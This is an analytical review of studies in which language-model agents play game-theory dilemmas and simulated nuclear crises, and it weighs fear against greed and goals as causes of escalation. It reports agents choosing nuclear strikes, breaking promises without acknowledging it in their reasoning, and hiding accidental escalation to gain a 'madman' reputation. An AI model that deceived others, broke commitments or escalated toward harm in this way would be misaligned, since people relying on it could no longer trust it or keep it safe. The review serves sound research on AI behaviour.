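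Chupilkin also sorted the agents' private reasoning by its main argument. Precautionary or preemptive arguments made up 27.9 per cent of entries in the two-agent game and 34.4 per cent with three agents. The increase is weak evidence of rising fear, because agents write one entry per period and long peaceful games therefore supply most of the entries. The 28 peaceful two-agent games contain 560 entries and the 52 wars only 106. About 186 of these entries were precautionary or preemptive, so at least 80 came from games in which nobody attacked.

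Finally, a security seeker that fears attack would normally want to strengthen its defences first, but agents in this game cannot arm, so it can protect itself only by striking.

### Games with fear and games with temptation

*GT-HarmBench* presents dilemmas as stories, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 stag hunts. Each model chose once for each side, without any message from the other side. The researchers then removed the stories and showed the models only the payoffs, with the actions labelled A and B. These are the percentages of dilemmas in which a model cooperated on both sides.

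| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, story | Prisoner's dilemma, payoffs only | Stag hunt, story | Stag hunt, payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 0 | 70 | 90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 0 | 85 | 88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 0 | 31 | 40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 0 | 20 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 8 | 84 | 22 |

Given only the payoffs, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash defected in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. They usually cooperated in the stag hunt, where playing safe makes sense only for a player who fears the other won't cooperate. Their defections in the prisoner's dilemma therefore look like a response to its incentives, with fear playing little part. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 often played safe even in the stag hunt, as a fearful player would.

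With the stories included, GPT-5.2 cooperated with itself more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, even though the prisoner's dilemma has all of the stag hunt's reasons to defect plus one more. The stories probably contributed to this, because defecting in one of these prisoner's dilemmas often means harming the public, whereas playing safe in a stag hunt can look like ordinary caution.

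Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, which were also tested, never both cooperated in a bare prisoner's dilemma. Yet in Chupilkin's two-agent game, which ranks the payoffs in much the same way, Sonnet agents kept the peace in all twenty runs, though he does not specify which version of Sonnet he used. The obvious difference is that his game could continue into later periods, which again suggests that Sonnet's agents valued those periods highly.

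### Whom reassurance should calm

If an agent attacks out of fear, reassurance should stop it. One form of reassurance is cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't reduce the sender's payoff. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) distinguishes two causes of failed cooperation. One is an information problem, where the sides lack accurate information and an honest message can help. The other is a commitment problem, where a side's promises aren't believable because it would gain by breaking them. This is why talk alone cannot solve the prisoner's dilemma.

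A promise of peace is not fully convincing in the stag hunt either. With the payoffs used here, an agent that has decided to attack gets 3 if its opponent holds back and 2 if the opponent attacks too, so it benefits from being believed when it promises peace, just as a peaceful agent does.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has argued that states can reassure each other with costly signals, which are gestures that an aggressor would be unwilling to make. The gesture has to hurt an aggressor more than it hurts a state that only seeks security. Suppose that Blue will attack unless a gesture persuades it to hold back. If Blue holds back, the other state's payoff rises from 2 to 4. A security seeker gains because both sides then restrain themselves, and an aggressor gains because it can attack a restrained Blue. If the gesture lowers either kind of state's payoff by 1, both kinds will make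 it, and Blue learns nothing. If it lowers the security seeker's payoff by 1 and the aggressor's by 3, only the security seeker will make it. Pulling invasion forces back from a border can work like this, since a state that planned to use them loses the most.

In the 1960s the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for states to begin making concessions when neither side trusts the other. One state announces a small concession, carries it out without waiting for an agreement, and invites a response. The next concession can be larger if the other side reciprocates, and if it takes advantage instead, the first state has lost little and can stop. Osgood called this procedure GRIT. *ALSO* (2026) includes nearly the same procedure, under the same name, among its strategy instructions for language model agents in conversation. The instruction is to take a small conciliatory step and "invite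 (but don't demand) reciprocation".

How an agent responds to reassurance can reveal why it attacks. Reassurance lowers *q*, the agent's estimate of the chance that the other will attack. A frightened agent with stag-hunt payoffs switches from attack to restraint when *q* falls below one third. A greedy agent in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma gains by attacking even when *q* is zero, so reassurance should not change its move. In Chicken, reassurance can provoke an attack, because a player that expects the other to back down does best by attacking.

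The result can still be misleading, because a frightened agent may disbelieve a message and so ignore it, and friendly language may make an agent more cooperative without changing what it expects. An experimenter therefore needs to ask the agent for its estimate of *q* and compare the effect of a reassuring message with that of an irrelevant one.

### Messages that nobody had read

Allowing messages in Chupilkin's game reduced the share of games that ended in war from 65 to 42.5 per cent, and GPT-5 Mini's wars fell from fifteen to six. Chupilkin concludes that communication reduces conflict by enabling signalling and reciprocity. Some of the agents tried to build trust. One GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND", which would have removed the fear of a surprise attack if the other agent had believed it. But in the eight-nation wargame, removing messages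 made no significant difference.

But the messages become visible only in the following period, so no agent had read one when it made its first choice. The difference arose in that first choice. Wars in the first period fell from 51 without messages to 33 with them. Of the games that got past the first period, one of the 29 without messages later ended in war, as did one of the 47 with them. Reassurance from the other agent therefore cannot explain the drop.

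Perhaps mentioning a public channel made the prompt sound more cooperative. Or the agents may have expected messages to help keep the peace later, which would make later periods more valuable and give them more to lose by attacking at once. An experimenter could test the first explanation by describing a channel but never delivering any messages through it. To test reassurance itself, the experimenter could deliver messages before the first choice.

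With messages, wars were also more likely to have only one attacker (27 of 34, compared with 25 of 52 without them). Chupilkin infers that messages are especially effective against mutual first strikes. Much of this change would happen even if messages had no special effect on mutual strikes, because when each agent attacks less often, both attack in a smaller share of wars. The same model-by-model calculation as before predicts about 22 one-sided wars out of 34, and chance could account for the other five.

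Messages greatly reduced the war rates of Gemini and GPT-5 Mini but hardly changed GPT-5's. This difference isn't enough to conclude that GPT-5 attacked out of greed and the other two out of fear, because no agent had received any reassurance when it made the choice that mattered.

### When the message arrives in time

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small open models played 19,200 ten-round games with copies of themselves. Half of the games allowed one-sentence messages, and both players saw the messages before either acted. The games included the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma, a version of Chicken called Snowdrift, and Harmony, in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

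Messages raised mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points in all four games. If they had worked by calming fear, they should have helped most in the stag hunt and least in Harmony, where a player has nothing to fear from cooperating. The similar gains suggest a different cause. Without messages, two of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, changed their action in more than 90 per cent of rounds, often alternating between cooperation and defection in step with their partner. Messages stopped most of this alternation, and once play settled, it was mostly cooperative. Larger models may not have this instability for messages to reduce.

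An agent also has good reason to doubt another model's promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public promises to nine models, which broke them in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Models might keep promises more often if they had chosen them. In most cases where a model broke a promise, its written reasoning did not acknowledge doing so. Even honest agents can misunderstand each other. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models treat announcements as binding and others do not, so pairing the two kinds produces lasting differences in payoff.

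### Stronger forms of reassurance

A binding commitment should reassure another agent more than a message does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that abandoning it is impossible or carries a penalty. It warns that the ability to make credible commitments is "dual-use" and can create new risks.

*GT-HarmBench* tested both kinds of reassurance with six models. One version of the prompt added that the other party had stated its intention to cooperate, and another that it had signed a contract with penalties and independent monitoring. Across all the dilemmas, the contract raised the share of socially best outcomes by only 3 percentage points. A mediator who recommended the cooperative action raised it by 31 points, but the models may simply have treated the recommendation as an instruction.

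In Chicken, reassurance increased mutual crashes from 6 per cent of cases to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts, because models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight. Contracts, the stronger assurance, led to more crashes, as the theory predicts for agents that want to win. The crashes were partly a product of the experiment's design, because each side's prompt described the other as the one that had committed itself, so both could go straight in the belief that it was safe. If one side had really been bound to swerve, the other would have won without a crash.

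*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* describes a market game in which each agent chooses how much to sell. Both agents began at 5, the level at which neither could gain by changing alone. In the second round, one made a concession by cutting its sales to 4. By the game's profit formula, this lowered its own profit from 25 to 24 and raised its rival's to 30. The rival then cut its sales to 4 as well, and by the fifth round both were selling 3.75 and earning about 28.

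This sequence resembles Osgood's, though the agents had announced nothing. The first agent made a small sacrifice, the second reciprocated, and both went further. But a greedy agent might also reciprocate if it expected higher profits from continued cooperation. Neither agent could destroy the other, so the first risked far less than a state that gives up weapons next to an armed neighbour.

A better test would use a game that doesn't reward exploiting a peaceful opponent, such as the four-player stag hunt in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026). Each player gets 10 points if all four hunt the stag. A player who hunts a hare always gets 3, and a stag hunter gets nothing if anyone else hunts a hare. Hunting the stag gives a higher expected score only if the chance that all three others will do so is above 30 per cent, which means about 67 per cent for each if they choose independently. An experimenter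 could let one player give up some of its points before the game as a signal, and vary the number. If the others were choosing the hare out of fear, a signal that made them more than 67 per cent confident in each other player hunting the stag should lead them to hunt it too.

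## Threats and counter-threats in simulated nuclear crises

In Chupilkin's game, an attack ended play before anyone could respond. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports on a longer game in which two nuclear-armed states can threaten each other, strike and strike back. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran it with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which all now have successors. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. In the other twelve, the prompt stated a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

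The two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has more nuclear weapons and State Beta has the larger army. On each turn, both agents choose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options. They see a verbal description of each option but not the number Payne uses to score it.

| Level | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures |
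| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, deployments, tests and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes short of all-out war |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of all-out nuclear attack |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The state that chooses the higher level gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game outright. A state that stays below its rival loses territory whatever the rival's motives are. An agent therefore has a reason to match a threat even if it only wants to keep its territory, and to go higher if it wants more.

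### How a rival's move reaches the next decision

Each turn has three phases. In the reflection phase, the agent assesses the crisis and rates its opponent's honesty and resolve. It then forecasts the opponent's next action and estimates the risk of miscalculation. Finally, it writes a public signal and privately chooses an action, which need not match the signal. The text from each phase goes word for word into the next phase.

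Neither agent sees the other's choice until both have chosen. Each agent reads its opponent's signal only on the following turn, together with the action that accompanied it. A signal therefore cannot warn the opponent about the current turn, but the opponent can use it afterwards to check whether the sender did what it announced. Threats such as "if you attack, we will respond" can still affect later turns.

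An agent comes to see a rival's move as a threat in the next turn's reflection phase. The prompt lists what the rival signalled and did on each of the last five turns, with a verdict such as "matched" or "major escalation beyond signal". A nuclear action that went far beyond its signal also enters a separate list of "significant past deceptions", where its weight falls by about 15 per cent a turn, so about a fifth remains after ten turns. These labels already suggest bad faith, so the agent doesn't have to infer it from the record.

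The threat then affects the agent's choice through the agent's forecast of its opponent's action. The agent must write a statement comparing its own action with that forecast. If it acts below the forecast level, it must explain why this is the best strategy, and if it acts at or above that level, it must explain why it accepts the risk.

On the fifth turn of Claude's game against itself, one agent wrote that both sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral". It added that backing down after the other side's nuclear posturing would show rivals everywhere that pressure worked, and it chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes. Two turns later, State Alpha threatened State Beta's cities (850), while Beta made a lesser nuclear threat (350). The gap won Alpha the game, although Alpha had earlier been about one point from defeat.

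These phases let researchers split reactivity into two parts. If an agent's forecast rises by 80 points when a rival's last action is 100 points higher, and each extra point of forecast raises the agent's own action by half a point, its reactivity is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. An agent may react weakly because it doesn't expect further hostility, or because it expects hostility and holds back anyway. Payne's public data include the forecast and the action for every turn, so other researchers could estimate both parts.

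### How often opponents stepped back

In 95 per cent of games, at least one side took an action at level 450 or above, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. The count includes actions that an accident had raised to 450 or more, and threats at levels 850 and 950, which states made three times before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold. King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives 95 per cent for nuclear signalling in its headline and for nuclear use in its text. Payne reports both figures, and the signalling figure is for games in which both sides signalled.

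Opponents seldom de-escalated. They lowered their level on the next turn after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18 per cent of actions at 450 or above. Payne's summary for a general audience, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) both give 25 per cent as the rate after nuclear use, but that figure covers nuclear-level actions of every kind. An appendix to the paper gives 14 per cent (four of 28) for actions at 450 or above. The difference from 18 per cent may be a single case, since five of 28 would be 18 per cent.

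Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) repeats this conclusion, but the figures show only that compliance was rare. Agents made 285 conditional threats, and the opponent "maintained or escalated" after 73 per cent of them. A threat meant to deter succeeds if the opponent goes no further, so some of the opponents that stayed at the same level may have been deterred. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats. In its quiet game against itself, any threat followed by continued restraint from the other side would count as a failure.

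Showing that threats caused escalation also requires knowing how often opponents de-escalate after conventional moves. Nuclear actions made opponents more likely to de-escalate if that rate is 15 per cent, but less likely if it is 40 per cent.

The rules may also have weakened threats. Until one side has acted at 450 or above, a threat of all-out nuclear attack earns no more territory than an ordinary nuclear threat at 350. Payne reports that the few successful threats came from states that had already shown they would follow through. But under this rule, a state's largest threats can earn more territory after it has used a nuclear weapon, even if its opponent already believed them.

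Payne also argues that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, citing the games in which each model played itself.

| Model | Mutual credibility | First nuclear-level move | Length | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns | No |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns | Yes |

The Claude game fits the claim, but the two GPT-5.2 agents were equally credible and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The Gemini agents trusted each other least and reached the nuclear level first. Three games in different scenarios cannot show how credibility affects escalation. Payne argues, more plausibly, that the effect depends on what each side has a reputation for, such as restraint or carrying out threats.

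### Forecast errors and spirals

Payne compared each forecast with what the opponent then did. A positive bias in the table means the model forecast less aggression than the opponent showed.

| Model | Average error (points) | Bias (points) | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |

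Payne calls the models' forecasts generally accurate, but the scale used to score them is uneven. GPT-5.2's forecasts were off by an average of 97 points, which is the distance on the scale from a formal protest to all-out conventional war. A forecast within 50 points counts as exact, even if the agent expected a protest and its opponent launched border incursions.

Some of the worst forecasting errors came just before a defeat. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might mask a real strategic strike, but forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2's next action was all-out nuclear war, though an accident had escalated it to that level.

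Payne connects the models' forecasting errors with Jervis's work on misperception, particularly with leaders before 1914 who underestimated their opponents' resolve. He reports that when models underestimated an opponent, they did so by 135 to 179 points on average. This average leaves out forecasts that were too high, so any forecaster would show a shortfall. The bias across all forecasts is more informative, and by that measure only GPT-5.2 clearly erred towards optimism.

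A spiral of exaggerated fear would require the opposite error, overestimating what opponents will do, and only Gemini clearly made it. Payne suggests that this may explain some of its aggression. Claude escalated steadily with almost no bias in its forecasts, so it apparently didn't need to overestimate its opponents' actions to escalate. But accurate forecasts don't rule out a spiral, because an agent that expects an attack can make the forecast come true by preparing for the attack and so provoking it. An agent can also predict an action correctly but misread the motive, which matters more in Jervis's account.

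Claude sometimes described the security dilemma explicitly. In a game against Gemini about fear of a first strike, it wrote that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations, and it de-escalated. In the game against itself, it recognised a spiral but escalated anyway. Gemini had also de-escalated in response to Claude's early patience, but Claude then gradually built up its advantage and won. This suggests that fear was not Claude's only motive, since Gemini's restraint should have reduced it.

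### Accidents as a test of perception

An action at level 125 or above has a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of rising by one to three rungs. An agent that tries to move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) can therefore end up launching a nuclear strike (450). The agent learns that this was an accident, but its opponent sees only the strike. This is the closest Payne comes to an experiment on perception, because the opponent has to interpret a hostile act that the agent did not choose.

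There were 46 accidents, which affected about 7 per cent of all actions and occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86 per cent). Payne reports that 86 per cent of games ended in a knockout, meaning that one side took a five-point lead, but Payne's table of game lengths lists 19 knockouts, or 90 per cent.

No agent told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompt suggested considering it. Some wrote that keeping quiet could help them. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its accidents had created an opportunity for a "madman" strategy because its opponent might now think it unpredictable. Claude wrote that an accident might instead have revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose. Admitting an accident would also have proved little, since a state that had struck deliberately could say the same thing.

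Payne reports that models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote of Claude's "consistent escalation bias" and unreliable signals. After another, Gemini wrote that Claude had exceeded its stated intentions in four of the last five turns. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances.

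The prompt encouraged opponents to blame an agent's character for accidental escalation. If an accident raised an agent's action above what it had signaled, the opponent's record showed an escalation beyond the signal, and a large enough jump was listed under "significant past deceptions".

A model that assumed its rival had exceeded its signals on purpose may also have been making the best guess. Suppose that accidents affect 10 per cent of a rival's nuclear-level actions and that the rival deliberately exceeds its signals in 40 per cent of the rest. It then exceeds them in 46 per cent of all such actions, and only about a fifth of these cases are accidents. If it deliberately exceeds them in only 5 per cent of the rest, more than two thirds of the cases are accidents. Claude exceeded its signals in 60 to 70 per cent of its actions above level 200, so an opponent that assumed intent would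 usually have been right. The same assumption would have been riskier against GPT-5.2, which exceeded its signals much less often.

A researcher could also use the accidents to measure how much opponents react, by comparing turns on which agents chose the same action but an accident raised it in only some cases. The comparison would have to hold constant the agent's own estimate of the risk of miscalculation, because the game makes accidents more likely when that estimate is high. Any systematic difference in what the opponent did next would then come from the accident. Payne gives examples but does not make this comparison. At least two accidents ended their games at once, so at most 44 could have drawn a response, which is probably enough to detect a strong reaction but not a weak one.

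The comparison could not establish that opponents reacted to perceived hostility. A state gains territory when it has an accident, so its opponent may instead be trying to recover what it lost. The opponent's next forecast would help distinguish these motives.

### Evidence for stable dispositions

The models behaved differently, and the differences persisted across games. Claude's average action was 187 in games without a deadline and 198 in games with one, while Gemini's was 183 and 180, respectively. Payne describes Claude as a calculating hawk and Gemini as a "madman" that deliberately seems unpredictable. He also sees similarities to how the companies' earlier models played in his repeated-game tournaments.

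No opponent in these games followed a script or stayed peaceful throughout, so a model that only reacted to hostility could have looked hawkish in most of them. GPT-5.2 came closest to a peaceful opponent when there was no deadline, and it lost all four of those games against other models. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, its game against Claude reached 575, a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland. GPT-5.2 never went above 250 in that scenario, so Claude must have escalated to 575. This is some of the best evidence in the tournament that Claude could be aggressive without an equally aggressive opponent.

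In the same scenario, the models may also have reacted to their opponents. Claude's game against Gemini reached 850, higher than its game against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 reached 250 against Claude but never exceeded 125 against itself. Each comparison uses only one game per pairing, so chance could explain either difference.

Payne argues that opponents escalated against GPT-5.2 because they trusted it to hold back. If so, the exchange mattered in the way predicted by the deterrence model rather than the spiral model.

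Claude never reached level 1,000, all-out nuclear war. Payne treats this as a learned limit, partly because GPT-5.2 and Gemini "proved willing" to go that far. But GPT-5.2 never chose that level either. Accidents raised its choices of 950 in one game and 725 in another to 1,000. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only escalate a model's action and that Payne's totals for each model include these accidental escalations. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and Gemini chose the third.

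The critique suggests that Claude may have been luckier than GPT-5.2. Payne counts ten instances in which Claude reached 850. If Claude chose that level each time, with a 10 per cent chance of an accident that was equally likely to raise it by one, two or three rungs, it had about an even chance of never reaching 1,000. Claude still never chose a level above 850, but the absence of an all-out war from its record is weak evidence that the two models differ.

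### Concessions and deadlines

No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, but this may reflect the rules rather than unconditional hawkishness. A concession loses territory unless the other side makes an equal or larger one, and the states cannot sign a settlement that leaves both better off. Several scenarios also state that backing down will embolden rivals or cause allies to defect. This explanation is simpler than Payne's suggestions that training may have made escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models thought any concession would ruin their reputation.

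The agents would not make concessions, but they did sometimes de-escalate. They returned their forces to pre-crisis positions 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their actions, and on other turns they moved to a lower level of force. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* incorrectly reported that no model ever chose de-escalation.

The scoring also obscures the most peaceful result. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the balance started at 0 or −0.3 and was only −0.48 after forty turns. A real crisis that ended this way would probably count as a stand-off, but Payne writes that every contest produced a decisive winner.

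GPT-5.2 escalated much more in games with a deadline. Its average action rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one, and it won six of eight games against other models, up from none of four. More hostile opponents probably don't explain all of this, since Claude's and Gemini's averages hardly changed. But GPT-5.2's peaceful game against itself lowers its average without a deadline, because about two fifths of those actions came from that game.

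Payne attributes the change to safety training that sets a high threshold for escalation rather than forbidding it. Ordinary last-round reasoning may explain part of it. In a contest for scarce minerals, the side with more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn and wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Its opponent had no later turn in which to retaliate, so the strike can be explained without an escalation spiral or a general preference for nuclear war.

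The deadline games also had different stories. One included a warning that hesitation meant annihilation, and another a warning that defeat would destroy the government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. The number of games is also small. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2's results, a split at least as uneven as none out of four versus six out of eight would still occur about 6 per cent of the time.

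### Critiques and follow-up work

A pseudonymous Substack critique, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, objects that the study has no confidence intervals, no human comparison group and no variation in prompt wording. It also says the change in GPT-5.2's win rate rests on seven games, but Payne lists twelve. The missing human group matters for claims that models lack people's horror of nuclear weapons, but not for comparisons between models. The fixed wording is a bigger problem for judging the models' dispositions, because all three read the same alarming descriptions of their rivals. State Alpha's briefing, for example, describes the other side's risk tolerance as "dangerously high" before the first move.

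An April 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, praises how Payne separates reflection, forecast and action. But it argues that treating games between models as wargames is a "category error", since wargames are a method for studying how people think. On this view, such games can reveal how models behave but offer little insight into a nuclear crisis that people control. The objection limits what Payne's results imply for human leaders, but not their use as evidence about why models escalate against each other.

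League and Dawson came closest to replicating Payne's work. They expected similar escalation in their two-state game but at first saw no war. Because they used their own game rather than rerunning Payne's, the different outcome does not show that his results were a fluke.

Wording can matter in other nuclear scenarios too. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites work by Touchent, who found that switching the language of reasoning from English to Japanese made certain models much less likely to recommend a nuclear strike. The benchmark itself varies the framing of otherwise identical scenarios and repeats each one with the answers in a different order. Payne's tournament has no such checks, so the differences he found between the three models might not hold with different wording.

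## Whether assigned goals create the conflict

A simulation contains a security dilemma only if its states seek nothing beyond safety. When a researcher instructs one state to gain territory, its neighbours have good reason to fear it. They may arm, and the game may end in war, but the assigned goal is enough to explain this without a hawkish model or a spiral of mistaken fears.

Political scientists had a similar argument about real states in the 1990s. In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), Randall Schweller objected that theories built on the security dilemma assume states want only to survive, and so leave out aggressors.

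1. In a security dilemma, no state wants to attack another.
2. A state that wants only safety arms because it believes that some other state might attack.
3. If no state wants to attack, this belief is false, and a state that learned the truth would have no reason to arm.
4. If some state does want to attack, the belief is true, and arming against that state is ordinary self-defence.
5. Conflict therefore comes either from a mistake or from an aggressor's aims. The lack of an authority above states is not enough to cause it.

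Schweller argued that a situation is no longer a security dilemma once a real aggressor exists, because one state is mobilising to expand and its targets are defending themselves.

Step 3 leaves open whether states can learn each other's true aims. Kydd argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that they often can. A state reveals its aims through costly signals, such as how it treats weaker neighbours and what forces it buys. Open debate makes a democracy's aims even easier to read. Two states have no reason to fight if each knows the other seeks only security, so on Kydd's account wars usually involve at least one aggressive state.

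### Doubt without an aggressor

The usual reply is that the possibility of an aggressor is enough to start a spiral, even if none exists. Jervis opens his 1978 article by saying that without an international sovereign, even states satisfied with the status quo have trouble reaching goals they share.

Little doubt is needed for this in the stag hunt from the earlier sections, where a security seeker attacks if it puts the chance of being attacked above one third. Suppose Red and Blue are both security seekers, and Red thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Blue is an aggressor. If only aggressors attacked, Red would hold back. But suppose Blue thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Red is an aggressor, and Red knows this. Red must then expect even a peaceful Blue to attack, so Red attacks too, although it correctly believes that Blue is probably peaceful and has made no error in its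 reasoning.

Knowing each other's goals does not guarantee peace either. If each state is certain that the other wants only safety but still expects an attack, it earns 2 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Kydd claims only that security seekers who recognise each other need not fight, not that fighting between them is impossible.

Schweller's argument therefore rules out a security dilemma only when one side really has been told to expand. A security dilemma is still possible when both sides have peaceful goals but neither knows that the other does. To tell which case a simulation contains, a reader has to know what goals the prompt assigned and what each agent knew about the other's goals.

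### Three versions of a border dispute

League and Dawson's border-dispute games at first seem to support Schweller, since the states went to war only in the third version, when Red had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. In the first version, the states staged nuclear demonstrations before they found a way to avoid war. In the second, Red's new tactical nuclear weapons shifted the balance somewhat in its favour and gave Blue a new threat to respond to, yet the states staged no demonstrations.

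The second game comes closest to a security dilemma, because one side grew stronger without orders to use its strength. The game ended peacefully, which is evidence against the idea that the model escalates whatever happens or reacts strongly to any new weapon.

The third game is not a security dilemma, since Red had become a revisionist state. League and Dawson don't report which side used nuclear weapons first or whether Blue knew about Red's orders. Red may have struck first to carry out its objective, or Blue may have struck first out of justified fear. They also don't say whether Red kept its new tactical weapons in this game. If it did, the weapons and the objective may together have led to the nuclear use, and only a game with the objective and the old arsenal could separate their effects.

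The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of games, which is unclear because League and Dawson describe their work both as three cases with a few runs each and as a three-run study. If each version ran once and one of the three games was going to turn nuclear by chance, there was a one in three chance that it would be the game with the objective, so the result would mean almost nothing. If each version ran three times and three of the nine games were going to turn nuclear by chance, there was only a 1 in 84 chance that they would be the three with the objective, so that result would be hard to dismiss.

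These games are also hard to compare with Payne's, where a state that stays below its rival loses territory. League and Dawson point out that their first two games differed from his in at least two ways. The players had no specified goals, and they described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. An agent that sees a nuclear strike on the menu every turn may consider one when it otherwise would not have thought of it.

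Their proposed experiment would vary both features while keeping the scenario and model version fixed. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. They write that if escalation depended on the game's structure, earlier studies would have measured the harness rather than the models.

### What models learn from writing on strategy

In their War on the Rocks article *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to treating games between models as wargames. They also trace escalation to the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy, by Schelling, Kahn, Jervis and others, explore threats, commitment and resolve. Far less has been written about keeping a conventional war from turning nuclear, or about ending a nuclear war after limited use of the weapons.

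Official statements may add to the imbalance. Deterrence works only if adversaries believe a state's threats, so governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie also think the literature presents victory as preferable to defeat, which could explain why models facing defeat turned to nuclear weapons. They offer all this as a plausible explanation but acknowledge that reasoning about how models weigh such influences is very uncertain.

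League and Dawson set their own hypothesis against this one, but the two are compatible. If the same model played all three versions of their game, its training text cannot explain why only the third went nuclear. It could still explain what the players did once Red had its objective. An order to settle a dispute on one's own terms does not mention nuclear weapons, and a state could carry it out through arbitration, economic pressure or a limited seizure of land, so the choice of nuclear weapons may have come from the training text even if the aim came from the prompt.

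League and Dawson also found some evidence that a model can follow its training text rather than the state of a game. In a set of Napoleonic wargames they ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history could also repeat a familiar sequence of nuclear threats, even if the threats served neither state's goals.

An experimenter could test the training-text explanation by keeping Red's objective the same and training the model further on, for example, accounts of crises that ended in compromise. If Red then pursued that objective without nuclear weapons, its original choice of nuclear weapons probably came from training.

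### Expansionist states in the eight-nation game

The eight states in Rivera and colleagues' simulation had conflicting goals even in the neutral opening. In its description, Orange wants to regain its historic borders "by all available means, including military interventions". Red wants more territory and does not recognise Pink's independence. Others mostly favour the existing order, such as Yellow, which is committed to peaceful coexistence. Newer games have kept this design. The six states that Drinkall simulated in 2025 also included revisionist and status-quo roles.

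Every agent read all eight descriptions on every turn, along with ratings of each state's aggression and willingness to use force, so Purple did not have to guess what Orange wanted. By Schweller's argument, if Orange and Purple armed against each other, they were an aggressor and its target. The game removes most of the uncertainty that could draw two peaceful states into a spiral, although an agent may still have doubted what it read.

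Rivera and colleagues also broke down the actions by state. The models mostly chose a similar mix of actions whichever state they were running, which suggests that assigned goals had little effect on ordinary behaviour. The most severe actions did differ by state, and Green, Pink and Yellow were rarely as violent as Blue, Orange, Purple and Red. Orange and Red had expansionist goals, while Blue and Purple opposed one or both of them, so the violence could have come from both ambition and the response to it. But Pink was rarely violent even though Red directly threatened it, so a real threat did not always lead to attack. Pink may have held back because it was weaker.

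In one variant, the researchers removed the states' goals but kept their histories. GPT-3.5 then chose a significantly smaller share of violent and nuclear actions. The other two models tested, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, showed no significant change, but they had committed almost no violent acts in the neutral opening even with their goals, so neither could have shown a clear drop.

GPT-3.5's average escalation score did not change significantly, but this is consistent with the drop in violence. Violent and nuclear acts made up only about a sixth of its original score, so removing them all would have lowered the average by 3.5 points, from 20.9 to about 17.4. If the variant's score was as uncertain as the original's, the margin of error on the difference was about 4.1 points, so even that drop would not have been statistically significant.

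The drop itself is also open to doubt. The researchers compared seven variants with the original prompt for each of three models, and about one of these 21 comparisons would look significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. Telling GPT-3.5 that the game was only a simulation may also have reduced its severe actions, so goals were perhaps not the only part of the prompt that mattered.

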